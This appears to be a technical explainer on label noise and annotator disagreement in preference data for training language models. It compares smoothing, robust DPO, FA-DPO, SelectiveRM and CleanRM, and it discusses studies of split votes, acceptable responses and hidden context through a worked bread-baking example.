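At an assumed flip rate of 0.3, each vote for A counts as 0.7 of a vote for A and 0.3 of a vote for B, and each vote for B counts as 0.7 for B and 0.3 for A. The seven votes for A and three for B then total 5.8 for A (7 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.3) and 4.2 for B. The model's target for A drops from 0.7 to 0.58, and the gap in implicit reward that fits the data drops from 0.85 to 0.32.

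That target is too low whether or not the three users chose the brief answer by mistake. If they did, it should be 1, and if they prefer the brief answer, it should stay at 0.7. The flipped labels have already moved the data towards an even split, and smoothing moves the target further in that direction.

Smoothing makes more sense when the dataset holds only one label for each pair. If that label is "A beat B", the ordinary loss sets no limit on the gap. With smoothing at 0.3, the loss is lowest when the model gives A a 70% chance of winning, so the gap stops growing at 0.85. This limits how confident the model can become from one vote, which may be useful even if the vote is correct.

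### The unbiased correction

Chowdhury and colleagues' method, robust DPO, subtracts the swapped loss where smoothing adds it, and then rescales:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(w \succ l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(l \succ w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

At a flip rate of 0.3, each vote for A now counts as 1.75 votes for A and −0.75 votes for B. Each vote for B counts as 1.75 for B and −0.75 for A. The ten labels add up to 10 votes for A (7 × 1.75 − 3 × 0.75) and none for B (3 × 1.75 − 7 × 0.75). In general the target is the formula for q solved for p:

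$$p = \frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon} = \frac{0.7-0.3}{1-0.6} = 1$$

The correction is unbiased in that this loss, averaged over the random flips, equals the ordinary loss on the labels before flipping. The method recovers the right preference if the three users chose by mistake, but it removes their real preference if they meant what they chose. The training data are the same in both cases, so whether the method treats their choices as mistakes depends entirely on the assumed flip rate.

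| Assumed flip rate | Target for A with smoothing | Target for A with the unbiased correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.54 | 1.50 |

The last target is impossible, since no probability exceeds 1. Even if everyone prefers A, a flip rate of 0.4 can't produce a split as wide as seven to three on average. The loss then has no minimum and keeps falling as the gap grows. The same happens with a single record at any flip rate above zero, so the method relies on many similar pairs to balance each other. Chowdhury and colleagues treat the flip rate as known in their theory and suggest tuning it on held-out data in practice.

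By their analysis, robust DPO also needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels, where ε is the flip rate. It needs about 6 times as many at a flip rate of 0.3 and 25 times as many at 0.4.

In their main experiment, the model had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true preferences. They kept only pairs whose scores differed clearly, then flipped 40% of the labels at random. DPO reached an average sentiment score of 0.99 on the clean labels. With the flipped labels, DPO reached 0.88, smoothing reached 0.83 and robust DPO reached 0.99.

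Smoothing's poor result is roughly what we should expect. The flips turn a unanimous preference into a 60% one, and smoothing at 0.4 lowers it to 52%, which leaves very little to learn from. Smoothing did help when the researchers trained a separate reward model on the flipped labels and then used reinforcement learning. It raised the score from 0.78 without a correction to 0.87, while the unbiased loss reached 0.94.

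### Dropping or swapping suspicious pairs

A developer can also look for individual labels that are probably wrong. One way is to train a reward model on all the pairs, find the pairs whose loser it scores higher, and drop those pairs or swap their labels. A common variant discards labels with a high loss. When the model has a gap of 0.85 on the bread question, a vote for A has a loss of 0.36 and a vote for B has a loss of 1.20, so this filter discards the votes for B.

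The idea has some basis in how neural networks learn. They tend to pick up general patterns first and memorise exceptions later. So a label that still has a high loss early in training may well be wrong, but it may also be a correct label on an unusual pair.

Dropping the three votes for B leaves seven for A, and swapping them gives A all ten. Both give a target of 1, as does the unbiased correction at a flip rate of 0.3. But the filter would give the same target for a six-to-four vote, because the reward model would still score A higher. The unbiased correction at least requires someone to state how many mistakes they expect.

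Xu and colleagues developed a more gradual version, Flipping-Aware DPO (FA-DPO). It estimates a flip rate for each pair from the lengths of the responses, how probable the model finds them, and how far apart their implicit rewards are. The estimated rate then enters the loss through the formula for q:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FA-DPO}} = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_x)\,p_\theta + \varepsilon_x(1-p_\theta)\big]$$

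Here p_θ is the probability that the model in training gives to the recorded label, and ε_x is the estimated flip rate for that pair. DPO gives a large weight to a label with a low p_θ, whereas FA-DPO can give it a small one. When p_θ is 0.1, for example, the DPO weight is 0.9, but the FA-DPO weight is 0.11 if the estimated flip rate is 0.3. At an estimated rate of 0.5 the FA-DPO weight is zero, and above 0.5 the step reverses, so the model learns the opposite preference.

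None of the features depend on which response won, so all ten votes on the bread question would get the same estimated flip rate. If that estimate were 0.3, the target would again be 1.

### Borrowing from similar texts or from a clean set

Two methods from 2026 use optimal transport, a mathematical way of matching two collections of items so that the total difference between matched items is as small as possible, to estimate which labels are wrong. Both work on single responses labelled good or bad, so they don't use preference pairs directly.

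The first is SelectiveRM, which Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. It repeats the following steps during training:

1. Turn each prompt and response into a list of numbers with a fixed language model, so that similar texts have similar numbers.
2. Score every response with the current reward model.
3. Compute a cost for matching any labelled response to any scored one. The cost is high if the texts differ or if the label and the score differ.
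4. Find the cheapest matching that covers only part of the data, say 80%, and leave the rest unmatched.
5. Update the reward model on the matched part.

SelectiveRM tends to leave out labels that contradict the scores of similar texts, because they are hard to match. It decides how much to leave out by first estimating the share of wrong labels with a separate tool. With 20% of the labels deliberately flipped in PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the reward model's mean squared error on clean test labels was 0.089 with ordinary training and 0.057 with SelectiveRM. The improvement in the language models trained on these scores was smaller. On HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.745 with SelectiveRM and 0.727 without it.

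Some of the same researchers then added a small set of labels that they assume are right. In *CleanRM* (2026), Pan, Yang and colleagues set aside 5% of the clean training labels and used them to estimate two flip rates for every response: μ, the chance that a good response gets a bad label, and ν, the chance that a bad response gets a good one. For a recorded label r, which is 1 for good and 0 for bad, the corrected label is

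$$\hat r = \frac{r-\nu}{1-\mu-\nu}$$

When μ and ν both equal ε, this is the correction from the bread example. CleanRM adjusts the estimated rates until the corrected labels, taken together with their texts, match the clean set as closely as possible, as measured by optimal transport. It then trains the reward model on an unbiased loss that uses those rates.

Using a separate rate for each response makes a large difference. On the HelpSteer dataset, ordinary training on noisy labels gave an R² of −0.19, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. The unbiased loss with one rate for all the data gave 0.10, and the full method, with its separate rates, gave 0.34.

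The clean set depends on somebody's judgement, though, and that judgement is then treated as correct. The paper illustrates noise with two responses that it describes as appropriate, one offering practical help and the other empathy. It assumes that the true preference is for practical help, so annotators who value reassurance count as deviating from it, even though they have made no mistake by the definition used here. If an expert auditor preferred detailed answers, CleanRM could likewise treat votes for the short bread answer as noise.

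### Results with injected noise

Nearly all the evidence for these methods comes from experiments with injected noise. Researchers take a dataset, treat its labels as correct, change a known share of them, and test the trained model against labels they left unchanged.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, did this with a reward model that learns from graded labels, which run from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). They replaced some labels with a random draw from the seven grades and measured how often the trained model ranked the better response higher on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. A random grade favours each response three times in seven and is a tie once in seven, so a replaced label often still favours the right response. The middle two columns below follow from these odds and apply to pairs whose original label favoured one response.

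| Labels replaced at random | Labels pointing the right way | Labels pointing the wrong way | RewardBench score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.843 |
| 25% | 86% | 11% | 0.804 |
| 50% | 71% | 21% | 0.757 |
| 75% | 57% | 32% | 0.722 |
| 100% | 43% | 43% | 0.532 |

Even with three quarters of the labels replaced, the model learned a fair amount, because the random labels mostly cancelled out and the rest were still consistent. Replacing half the labels reverses only about a fifth of them, which is much milder than the 40% flips in Chowdhury and colleagues' experiment. The researchers also shifted labels up or down by one grade, which can turn a slight preference into a tie but never reverses it. Even when they shifted every label, the score was 0.846. Scores in the runs with shifted labels varied between 0.808 and 0.846 with no clear trend, so the drop at 25% random labels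 could partly be luck.

Labelling mistakes that follow a pattern do more damage. Xu and colleagues chose which labels to flip with a simple formula based on features of the responses, then compared several methods on UltraFeedback with a 1-billion-parameter model. Accuracy below is the share of clean test pairs that the trained model's implicit rewards rank correctly. The win rate is how often a judge model preferred the trained model's responses to those of the model before preference training, counting a tie as half a win.

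| Method | Accuracy, no flips | Accuracy, 40% flips | Win rate, no flips | Win rate, 40% flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 68.2 | 51.9 | 67.0 | 64.4 |
| Smoothing | 67.2 | 53.9 | 66.7 | 67.1 |
| Robust DPO | 70.1 | 47.7 | 65.6 | 57.8 |
| FA-DPO | 73.1 | 70.8 | 66.9 | 69.8 |

Robust DPO, which had corrected almost perfectly for 40% random flips in the film-review experiment, did worse here than DPO with no correction. Its formula assumes that mistakes are spread evenly, and these were not. FA-DPO did far better, but the experiment favoured it, because the researchers used a logistic formula to choose which pairs to flip and FA-DPO fits a logistic formula to find them. They did make the task somewhat harder by letting FA-DPO use only the lengths of the responses. Without injected flips, FA-DPO was more accurate than DPO but had practically the same win rate.

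The damage also varies widely with the dataset and the measure. *ROPO* cites a finding that ten percentage points more noise can cut DPO's win rate by 30%. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, flipping 10% of the labels lowered DPO's win rate from 67.0 to 60.1 on UltraFeedback, but from 87.0 to 34.1 on a version of Anthropic's data. With 40% of labels flipped, DPO's accuracy on UltraFeedback fell almost to chance, while its win rate hardly moved. In Im and Li's theoretical analysis, *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, the loss of performance also depends on the data distribution and the number of samples, as well as on the noise rate.

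Random flips are an artificial test because the experimenter knows how many labels are wrong and that each has a right answer. Several experiments also begin by removing the pairs on which careful people are most likely to disagree. Chowdhury and colleagues kept only pairs with clearly different sentiment scores, and Xu and colleagues filtered out UltraFeedback pairs with similar ratings before injecting flips. Restoring the original labels shows that a method can undo the experimenter's changes, but the test cannot penalise it for removing a real preference.

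### The estimate that 39% of HH-RLHF is noisy

A few researchers have tried to measure the noise in existing datasets. Pan, Yang and colleagues published estimates for five datasets along with SelectiveRM. Their most striking estimate was for HH-RLHF, the public release of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, where they flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples (39%) as potentially noisy.

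They used Cleanlab, an open-source tool that looks for labels that seem unlikely given a classifier's predictions. In its standard method, a classifier estimates how likely each example is to have each label, without having trained on that example. For each label, the tool averages this probability over all the examples that carry the label. It flags an example, without asking the annotator to recheck it, when the probability of the other label is higher than the other label's average.

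To see how this treats a consistent minority, suppose a thousand questions like the bread one are each labelled by one random user, and nobody makes a mistake. The detailed answer wins 700 times and the brief one 300 times. That gives 2,000 responses, half labelled "won" and half "lost". An accurate classifier gives every detailed answer a 70% chance of having won and every brief answer a 30% chance. The average chance of "won" among the winners is 0.58 (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), and the average chance of "lost" among the losers is also 0.58.

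The tool flags the 300 detailed answers that lost, because each has a 70% chance of "won", which is above the 0.58 threshold. It also flags the 300 brief answers that won, because each has a 70% chance of "lost". It flags nothing else, so the estimated noise is 600 labels out of 2,000, or 30%. Yet every label records a careful preference, and all the flagged ones come from users who wanted the brief answer.

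Another problem is that SelectiveRM works on single responses. HH-RLHF's training set contains 160,800 pairs, and 321,600 is exactly twice that, so the researchers presumably labelled each response separately according to whether it won or lost. But that label also depends on the other response in the pair, which the classifier doesn't read, so a good response can be labelled a loser and a poor one a winner. Suppose the quality of responses is spread evenly from worst to best, and the better of two random responses always wins. Even with a classifier that measures quality perfectly, the tool would flag one response in nine, although none of the labels are wrong. If the classifier can't predict the labels at all and its probabilities scatter around 50%, the tool flags about half.

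The other estimates fit this explanation. Only SHP, which compares pairs of Reddit comments by their votes, has a higher figure, at 48%. The figures are low for UltraFeedback (6%), HelpSteer (4%) and PKU-SafeRLHF (1%), which all have ratings for individual responses. Much of the 39% probably reflects how hard it is to guess the outcome of a comparison from one response, so the true share of mistakes could be much lower. It could also be higher than 39%, because the classifier can learn a mistake that most annotators make, and the tool will then leave those labels alone.

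SelectiveRM also uses the estimate to decide how much data to ignore. With an estimate of 30%, it would match only 70% of the labels on questions like the bread one and leave out those that contradict the labels of similar texts. The researchers acknowledge that the method can fail if wrong labels follow a pattern that resembles the correct ones. It can also leave out labels that reflect a minority preference, which aren't wrong but consistently differ from what most people chose on similar questions. With those labels gone, the reward model would learn from 700 questions on which everyone appears to prefer the detailed answer.

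## When other people would have chosen the loser

If someone else had labelled the 300 questions that SelectiveRM leaves out in this example, the detailed answer would probably have won. Researchers can't see this in a dataset with one annotator per question, so they need several labels for each pair to study disagreement. They then have to work out which split votes come from real differences in preference.

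### What can split a vote

Disagreement here means that annotators understand the request in the same way, judge carefully and still prefer different responses. A seven-to-three vote on the bread question can also come from mistakes, from people who have no preference and pick at random, or from people who read the question differently. Someone who reads it as a question about chemistry will want the four-paragraph response, while someone who reads it as "can I skip this step?" will want the two-sentence one. They might agree if they knew what the person asking meant.

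Indifference is easy to confuse with disagreement. If ten users find both answers equally good and choose by coin toss, they will split seven to three, or more unevenly, about a third of the time. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) therefore let annotators answer that they had no preference. They recruited 33 people from a graduate computer science course to judge 720 pairs from Anthropic's data, with two people per pair. The two gave the same answer on 59% of pairs. On another 22%, one had a preference and the other had none, and on 19% they preferred opposite responses. So in more than half of the mismatches, one person was indifferent. A form without the no-preference option would have made that person choose, and about half of those choices would have looked like disagreement.

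The same people also rated each response separately from 1 to 5. In both formats, Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the two annotators were at least three points apart. Only about a quarter of the items that were ambiguous in one format were also ambiguous in the other. Some of this mismatch is presumably chance, since each item had only two annotators, but it is a reason not to treat a split vote as a fixed property of the pair.

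How much annotators disagree depends on what they have to judge. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, place annotation tasks on a scale from the observable to the personal. If annotators count how often the name "Susan" appears in a document, there is one right answer, and anyone who gives a different one has made a mistake. If they decide what a blurry picture shows, good instructions settle most cases, and reasonable people will differ on the rest. If they decide whether a remark is sexist, they draw on their own experience and beliefs, and Kraus and Kroll argue that researchers should keep these differences as information. They add that subjective tasks also produce careless labels, so researchers should not keep every dissenting vote. A single preference pair can involve judgments from different parts of the scale. For example, two answers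 about bread may differ both in a fact that anyone can look up and in length, on which readers' preferences vary.

Stricter instructions raise agreement among annotators, but sometimes their labels then measure the wrong thing. Kraus and Kroll retell a story about researchers at UCLA who sorted television programmes by how violent they were and concentrated on getting annotators to agree. They succeeded, but *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Likewise, if annotators were told to prefer the more detailed answer, all ten would vote for Answer A, but three of the users would still want Answer B.

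### How often annotators split, and over what

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of split votes in ordinary preference data. Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual labels behind two datasets whose developers had published only combined ones. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each labeled by four annotators, who chose a response or a tie and marked any preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each labeled by three to five annotators, who rated both responses from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference in these ratings as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

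A pair counts as a diverging preference if the annotators differed over which response was better, unless they all reported only ties or slight preferences. This exception removes many pairs on which people were close to indifferent. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 were diverging. If both sides must include a significant preference, the shares drop to 11% and 15%, and HelpSteer2 has the higher rate. The rates depend on the definition and on how annotators are asked for their preferences.

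Disagreement rates also depend on how many people judge each pair. On the bread question, three users chosen at random from the ten will disagree 70% of the time, and four will disagree 83% of the time. So some pairs that look unanimous in these datasets would have shown disagreement with more annotators.

Zhang and colleagues read 100 contested pairs from each dataset to find out why people disagreed, and listed ten causes. One pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

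| Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt allows several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is capable of | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
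| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. One prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response lists factors to consider and is 356 words long, while the other is 53 words long and starts by saying that it depends on personal preference. Another prompt is "Pretend you are a postgresql server", a type of database software. One response introduces itself as a server and describes its strengths, while the other prints the prompt that a real server would show and waits for a command. Both do what the user asked, but they interpret the request differently. A third pair concerns a video game about overthrowing the US government. One response refuses to help, while the other calls the question fascinating and starts discussing it. Disputes over safety and types of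 refusal appear only in MultiPref, which includes prompts that Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote to provoke harmful responses.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that taste or an underspecified prompt influenced over 75% of the disagreements, and that most disagreements reflect individual preferences, with annotator error playing a smaller part. The first claim has decent support. Three of the researchers separately coded another 50 pairs from each dataset. When only identical sets of causes counted as agreement, their Cohen's kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Krippendorff's alpha, calculated with partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. These scores show reasonable agreement, though the researchers still often differed over why annotators had disagreed about a pair.

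The claim about annotator error is weaker. The "errors" in the list are mistakes in the responses, which some annotators missed or considered minor. The list has no category for annotators who clicked the wrong button or stopped reading, and a coder can't detect such slips from the text of the two responses. If the responses also differ in length, as they usually do, the coder can easily attribute the split to length. The figures therefore show that most split votes have a sensible possible explanation, but not how many of the dissenting annotators would give the same answer again.

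### How reward models score contested pairs

A reward model could still handle such pairs well by giving the two responses similar scores. Zhang and colleagues tested whether Bradley-Terry reward models built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct do this. For each of the two datasets, they trained one model on the majority label for each pair and another on every annotator's label. They tested the models on 500 held-out pairs, along with Skywork, a 27-billion-parameter reward model from other developers.

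The first two columns of figures below give the average probability that a reward model assigned to the response it scored higher, so 0.5 would mean no preference. "Agreed preference" means that no annotator chose the response that the majority rejected, and "agreed tie" means that most annotators called the pair a tie. The last column shows how well the gap between the scores identifies contested pairs, which have significant preferences on both sides. It is roughly the chance that a contested pair has a smaller gap than an uncontested one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

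| Reward model | Agreed preference | Agreed tie | Spotting contested pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiPref, majority labels | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| MultiPref, all labels | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| HelpSteer2, majority labels | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| HelpSteer2, all labels | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Skywork, tested on MultiPref | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.49 |

All five models were less confident on ties than on agreed preferences, so they had partly learned to distinguish having a preference from having none, but none could tell contested pairs from the rest. Another reward model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's combined 1-to-5 ratings, scored the two responses 1.57 points apart on agreed preferences and 0.86 apart on agreed ties. On contested pairs the gap was 1.22, about halfway between, and it rose to 1.34 when people disagreed more strongly, with significant preferences on both sides.

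Training on every label lowered the models' confidence on all pairs and didn't help them identify the contested ones. This is consistent with the earlier evidence that a reward model's probabilities can match how often people prefer a response, because they can match on average without matching on each pair. Suppose people are unanimous on half of the pairs in a dataset and evenly split on the other half. A reward model that gives the favourite a 75% chance on every pair has the correct average, but its probability is too low for the unanimous pairs and too high for the split ones.

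A single score per response also can't distinguish indifference from disagreement. Two responses can get the same score because no one prefers either, or because half the users strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other. Zhang and colleagues' own reward models, which predict a range of scores for each response, did better at telling these cases apart.

Model annotators have a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues gave the pairs to a language model with a standard judging prompt that allowed ties. On MultiPref, the model picked a winner in 73.8% of the contested pairs, about as often as in the agreed preferences (73.1%) and much more often than in the agreed ties (42.6%). On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner somewhat less often in the contested pairs (57.3%) than in the agreed preferences (64.6%), and it did so in 51.9% of the agreed ties.

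The judge also favored certain kinds of response on contested pairs. When one response complied with a request and the other refused, the judge preferred compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. Refusals that plainly stated an inability to help lost 71% of their comparisons, while those that suggested a solution won 74%. For ambiguous prompts, responses that covered several readings averaged 8.48 out of 10, while clarifying questions averaged 6.94. A judge with such consistent biases could harm a minority preference more than randomly chosen human annotators would. In the example with a thousand questions, random users chose the short answer 300 times, but a model that favors detailed answers might never choose it.

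### Preferred and acceptable

We can't tell from a vote for Answer A what the voter thinks of Answer B. The seven users who prefer the detailed answer might all be happy with the short one. The other three might find four paragraphs mildly tedious, or they might be unable to use them with dough on their hands. Training on the vote has the same effect in each case, but a user who gets their second choice loses little if it is still a good answer, and much more if they can't use it.

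*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the question of when Malaysia became independent as an example. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and in 1963 Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. Either year can be a good answer, depending on which event the person has in mind. If most annotators pick 1957, then 1963 becomes the loser and gets the same label as a wrong answer such as 1857 would.

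Chua and colleagues collected topics from Malaysian online discussions and used a language model to turn them into prompts about subjects such as religion, language and work. Three models each responded to every prompt. Twenty Malaysian participants marked responses as acceptable or not and gave a short reason for each verdict. They could accept all three responses or none. Three participants judged the responses to each of the 107 prompts in the final set.

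On 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two responses were acceptable to two or more of the three judges. A dataset that keeps only the most popular response would discard the others. For example, on a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three judges accepted a response with pragmatic advice, and two of them also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations.

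Chance alone could produce the 79%, so it isn't strong evidence of hidden agreement. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If each verdict were independent and random, with a 65% chance of "acceptable", at least two of three judges would accept a response 72% of the time, and about 80% of prompts would have two or more such responses. The participants gave reasons for their verdicts, so the verdicts were presumably not random. Still, the 79% mostly reflects how readily people accepted responses and how low the bar of two judges is.

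The individual verdicts are more informative for preference pairs, because they need no majority. In 225 of 321 cases (70%), a participant accepted more than one response to the same prompt. From the published counts one can work out what would happen if each participant had instead compared two of the three responses, picked at random:

| The same person's view of the two responses | Share of comparisons |
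| --- | --- |
| Both acceptable | 41% |
| One acceptable, one not | 48% |
| Neither acceptable | 11% |

In about two out of five comparisons, the person who rejected the loser would still have found it acceptable. In one out of nine, they would have found even the winner unacceptable. A preference label would be the same in all three rows.

Chua and colleagues also argue that picking one winner distorts which responses look popular. Response A came first on 57 prompts, B on 36 and C on 14, although B had the most acceptances overall (220, compared with 212 for A and 193 for C). But on 44 prompts, two or more responses tied for first, so the order depends heavily on how the researchers broke the ties. A rule that gave ties to the response listed first would favour A in this way.

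The study had only twenty participants, who don't represent Malaysia, and its setting encouraged generous verdicts. The researchers chose topics on which people's backgrounds might lead them to different answers, and told participants that there was no single correct one. The three responses were supposed to agree, disagree and take a balanced position, but on sensitive prompts they sometimes took the same cautious stance, so it is less surprising that participants accepted several of them. Chua and colleagues think 79% is probably an underestimate, because random assignment may have given regional or ethnic questions to people without the relevant background. But lacking that background could lead people to accept either more responses or fewer. The researchers trained no model on the verdicts, so the study doesn't show how much a trained model would lose.

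### Letting annotators reject both responses

Collecting a separate verdict on every response is one way to learn what people find acceptable. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, propose a smaller change. They keep the comparison but add the option to reject both responses. The chances of the possible choices are then

$$P(\text{choose } A) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{1 + e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}}, \qquad P(\text{reject both}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}}$$

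and the formula for choosing B has e^(R_B) on top. The 1 in the denominator is e⁰, because the model fixes the score of rejecting both at zero. Dividing one formula by the other shows what a score now means:

$$R_A = \log \frac{P(\text{choose } A)}{P(\text{reject both})}$$

Rho and Lee count a response as acceptable if its score is positive, which means annotators are more likely to choose it than to reject both responses. The Bradley-Terry model can't learn such a threshold because it uses only the gap between the two scores. When annotators can reject both, raising both scores would make rejections rarer, so the data determine the scores' level as well as the gap.

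Suppose seven users choose Answer A, three choose Answer B and one rejects both. The fitted scores are ln(7/1) ≈ 1.95 for A and ln(3/1) ≈ 1.10 for B, so both answers pass. If twenty users had rejected both, the scores would be ln(7/20) ≈ −1.05 and ln(3/20) ≈ −1.90, and both would fail. The gap is 0.85 in either case, and a Bradley-Terry model could have learned only that gap from the ten users who chose an answer. The threshold can also differ between prompts. People may reject a slightly inaccurate answer to a factual question but tolerate a similar flaw in a story.

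Rho and Lee tested the idea only on simulated annotators. A sentiment classifier scored continuations of film reviews, random noise made its choices less predictable, and a negative continuation could lose to the option of rejecting both. They then had a small language model write 32 continuations for each of 1,000 prompts and took the one with the highest score. With the threshold at zero, the reward model approved an unacceptable continuation 210 times. With fewer continuations at a time and a stricter threshold, it did so 63 times, and average quality fell only slightly. Real annotators of NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference dataset could similarly mark that neither response was valid, but the developers removed those pairs when they cleaned the data.

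The reject-all option helps more with bad winners than with good losers. An annotator who picks A indicates that A is good enough but doesn't indicate whether B is. In Rho and Lee's test data, a chosen response counts as acceptable, both responses in a rejected pair count as unacceptable, and a response that lost to a chosen one gets no label. The reward model can learn that B is acceptable only from people who chose B or from comparisons involving similar responses. If everyone finds both answers good but likes A a little better, nobody chooses B, and its score can fall below zero, like that of an unusable response. Collecting a separate verdict on each response, as Chua and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

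A single threshold also averages over people. If 60 of 100 users accept a response shown on its own and 40 reject it, its score is ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41. That is above zero, so the response counts as acceptable for all 100.

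## When the loser suits another context, and what pooling does to it

All ten votes on the bread question could come from one person. Suppose a home baker asks it ten times and picks Answer A the seven times they are reading in the evening and Answer B the three times they have dough on their hands. The baker makes no mistakes and has no one else to disagree with, but the dataset contains the same ten labels as before, and training fits the same 70% preference.

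A preference depends on context if the same person would reverse it given a different purpose, reader or instructions. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) connect this with a distinction by the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgement basic if it is supposed to hold in all conceivable circumstances, and non-basic otherwise. Pitis and colleagues think that many preference pairs, perhaps most, require non-basic judgements from annotators. For example, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor, and the better answer to an etiquette question may depend on where the user lives.

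### Hidden context

If the dataset doesn't record whether the baker was baking, the model can't learn when to be brief. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context, which they define as anything that affects the label but is not part of the reward model's input. It includes who the annotator was, what instructions they had and what they wanted the response for. It also includes lapses of judgement, so finding hidden context in a dataset doesn't show that any particular loser deserved to win.

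Their main example is a made-up company whose chatbot helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers which responses they find helpful, including whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This saves most users a small annoyance but badly hurts the students who need the grant to afford college.

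Suppose that 80% of users have high incomes and each loses 1 point of benefit from reading about the grant, while each of the others gains 20. Mentioning the grant then raises the average benefit by 3.2 points (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1), but the response that mentions it loses 80% of the comparisons. The labels record which response each user preferred, but not how much it mattered to them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also studied a real dataset, HH-RLHF, which mixes helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in about equal numbers. A reward model trained on the mixture receives no label showing which criterion applied to each pair. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), each paired with one safe and one harmful response.

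| Training data | Harmful response scored higher | Agreement with helpfulness labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness labels | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness labels | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, mixed together | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The safe response is usually a refusal, so the harmful one often looks better when judged on helpfulness. Mixing the labels lowered agreement on helpfulness by only 4.4 points, presumably because most prompts show which criterion applies. A reward model can learn to recognise the crowdworkers' attempts to provoke harmful responses, but this clue is less reliable for jailbreaks, which disguise their purpose. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response, but a developer who knows which criterion each annotator used could also record it.

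### Writing the context into the prompt

To test whether models can use recorded context, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in which the better response depends on the context. In one example, the prompt is to write an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response covers nutrition and history, and the other covers the economics of the pizza industry. The first should win if the essay is for a nutrition class, and the second if it is for a business competition. Every response in the dataset wins in one context and loses in another, so a model that isn't given the context can do no better than chance.

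Without context, all the models tested were right between 49% and 53% of the time. The table shows how often some of them were right when the prompt included either a one-sentence criterion or a longer description of the user's situation.

| Model | With a criterion | With a situation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 67.9% | 63.4% |
| UltraRM, a 13B reward model | 87.6% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% |
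| Pitis and colleagues' 7B reward model | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| People, on 100 examples | 97% | 95% |

Preferences that look random can therefore become almost fully predictable. But this test was easy by design, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote each response to suit one of the contexts, and the best model had trained on examples of the same kind. On another dataset, where the context was a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model), Pitis and colleagues' own model reached 78.7% and GPT-4 Turbo 64.0%.

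Recording the context of a preference helps only if the model learns to use it, and some models barely react to context even when it is explicit. The researchers took human votes from Chatbot Arena and added an instruction to give poor responses higher ratings, which should have reversed the models' choices. UltraRM's agreement with the votes fell only from 77% to 72%. GPT-4 Turbo's fell from 72% to 39%, where a full reversal would have meant 28%.

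Asking annotators for a context with every label would be expensive, so Pitis and colleagues tried to infer it from earlier choices. They invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo label pairs as each user would. They then had GPT-4 Turbo infer a user's profile from some of that user's choices, and the 7B reward model used the inferred profile to predict the user's other choices. The reward model's accuracy was 52.8% without a profile, 63.7% with a profile inferred from two choices, 76.2% with one inferred from 32 choices, and 80.3% with the true profile. This method requires knowing which choices came from the same user, information that anonymous data lack.

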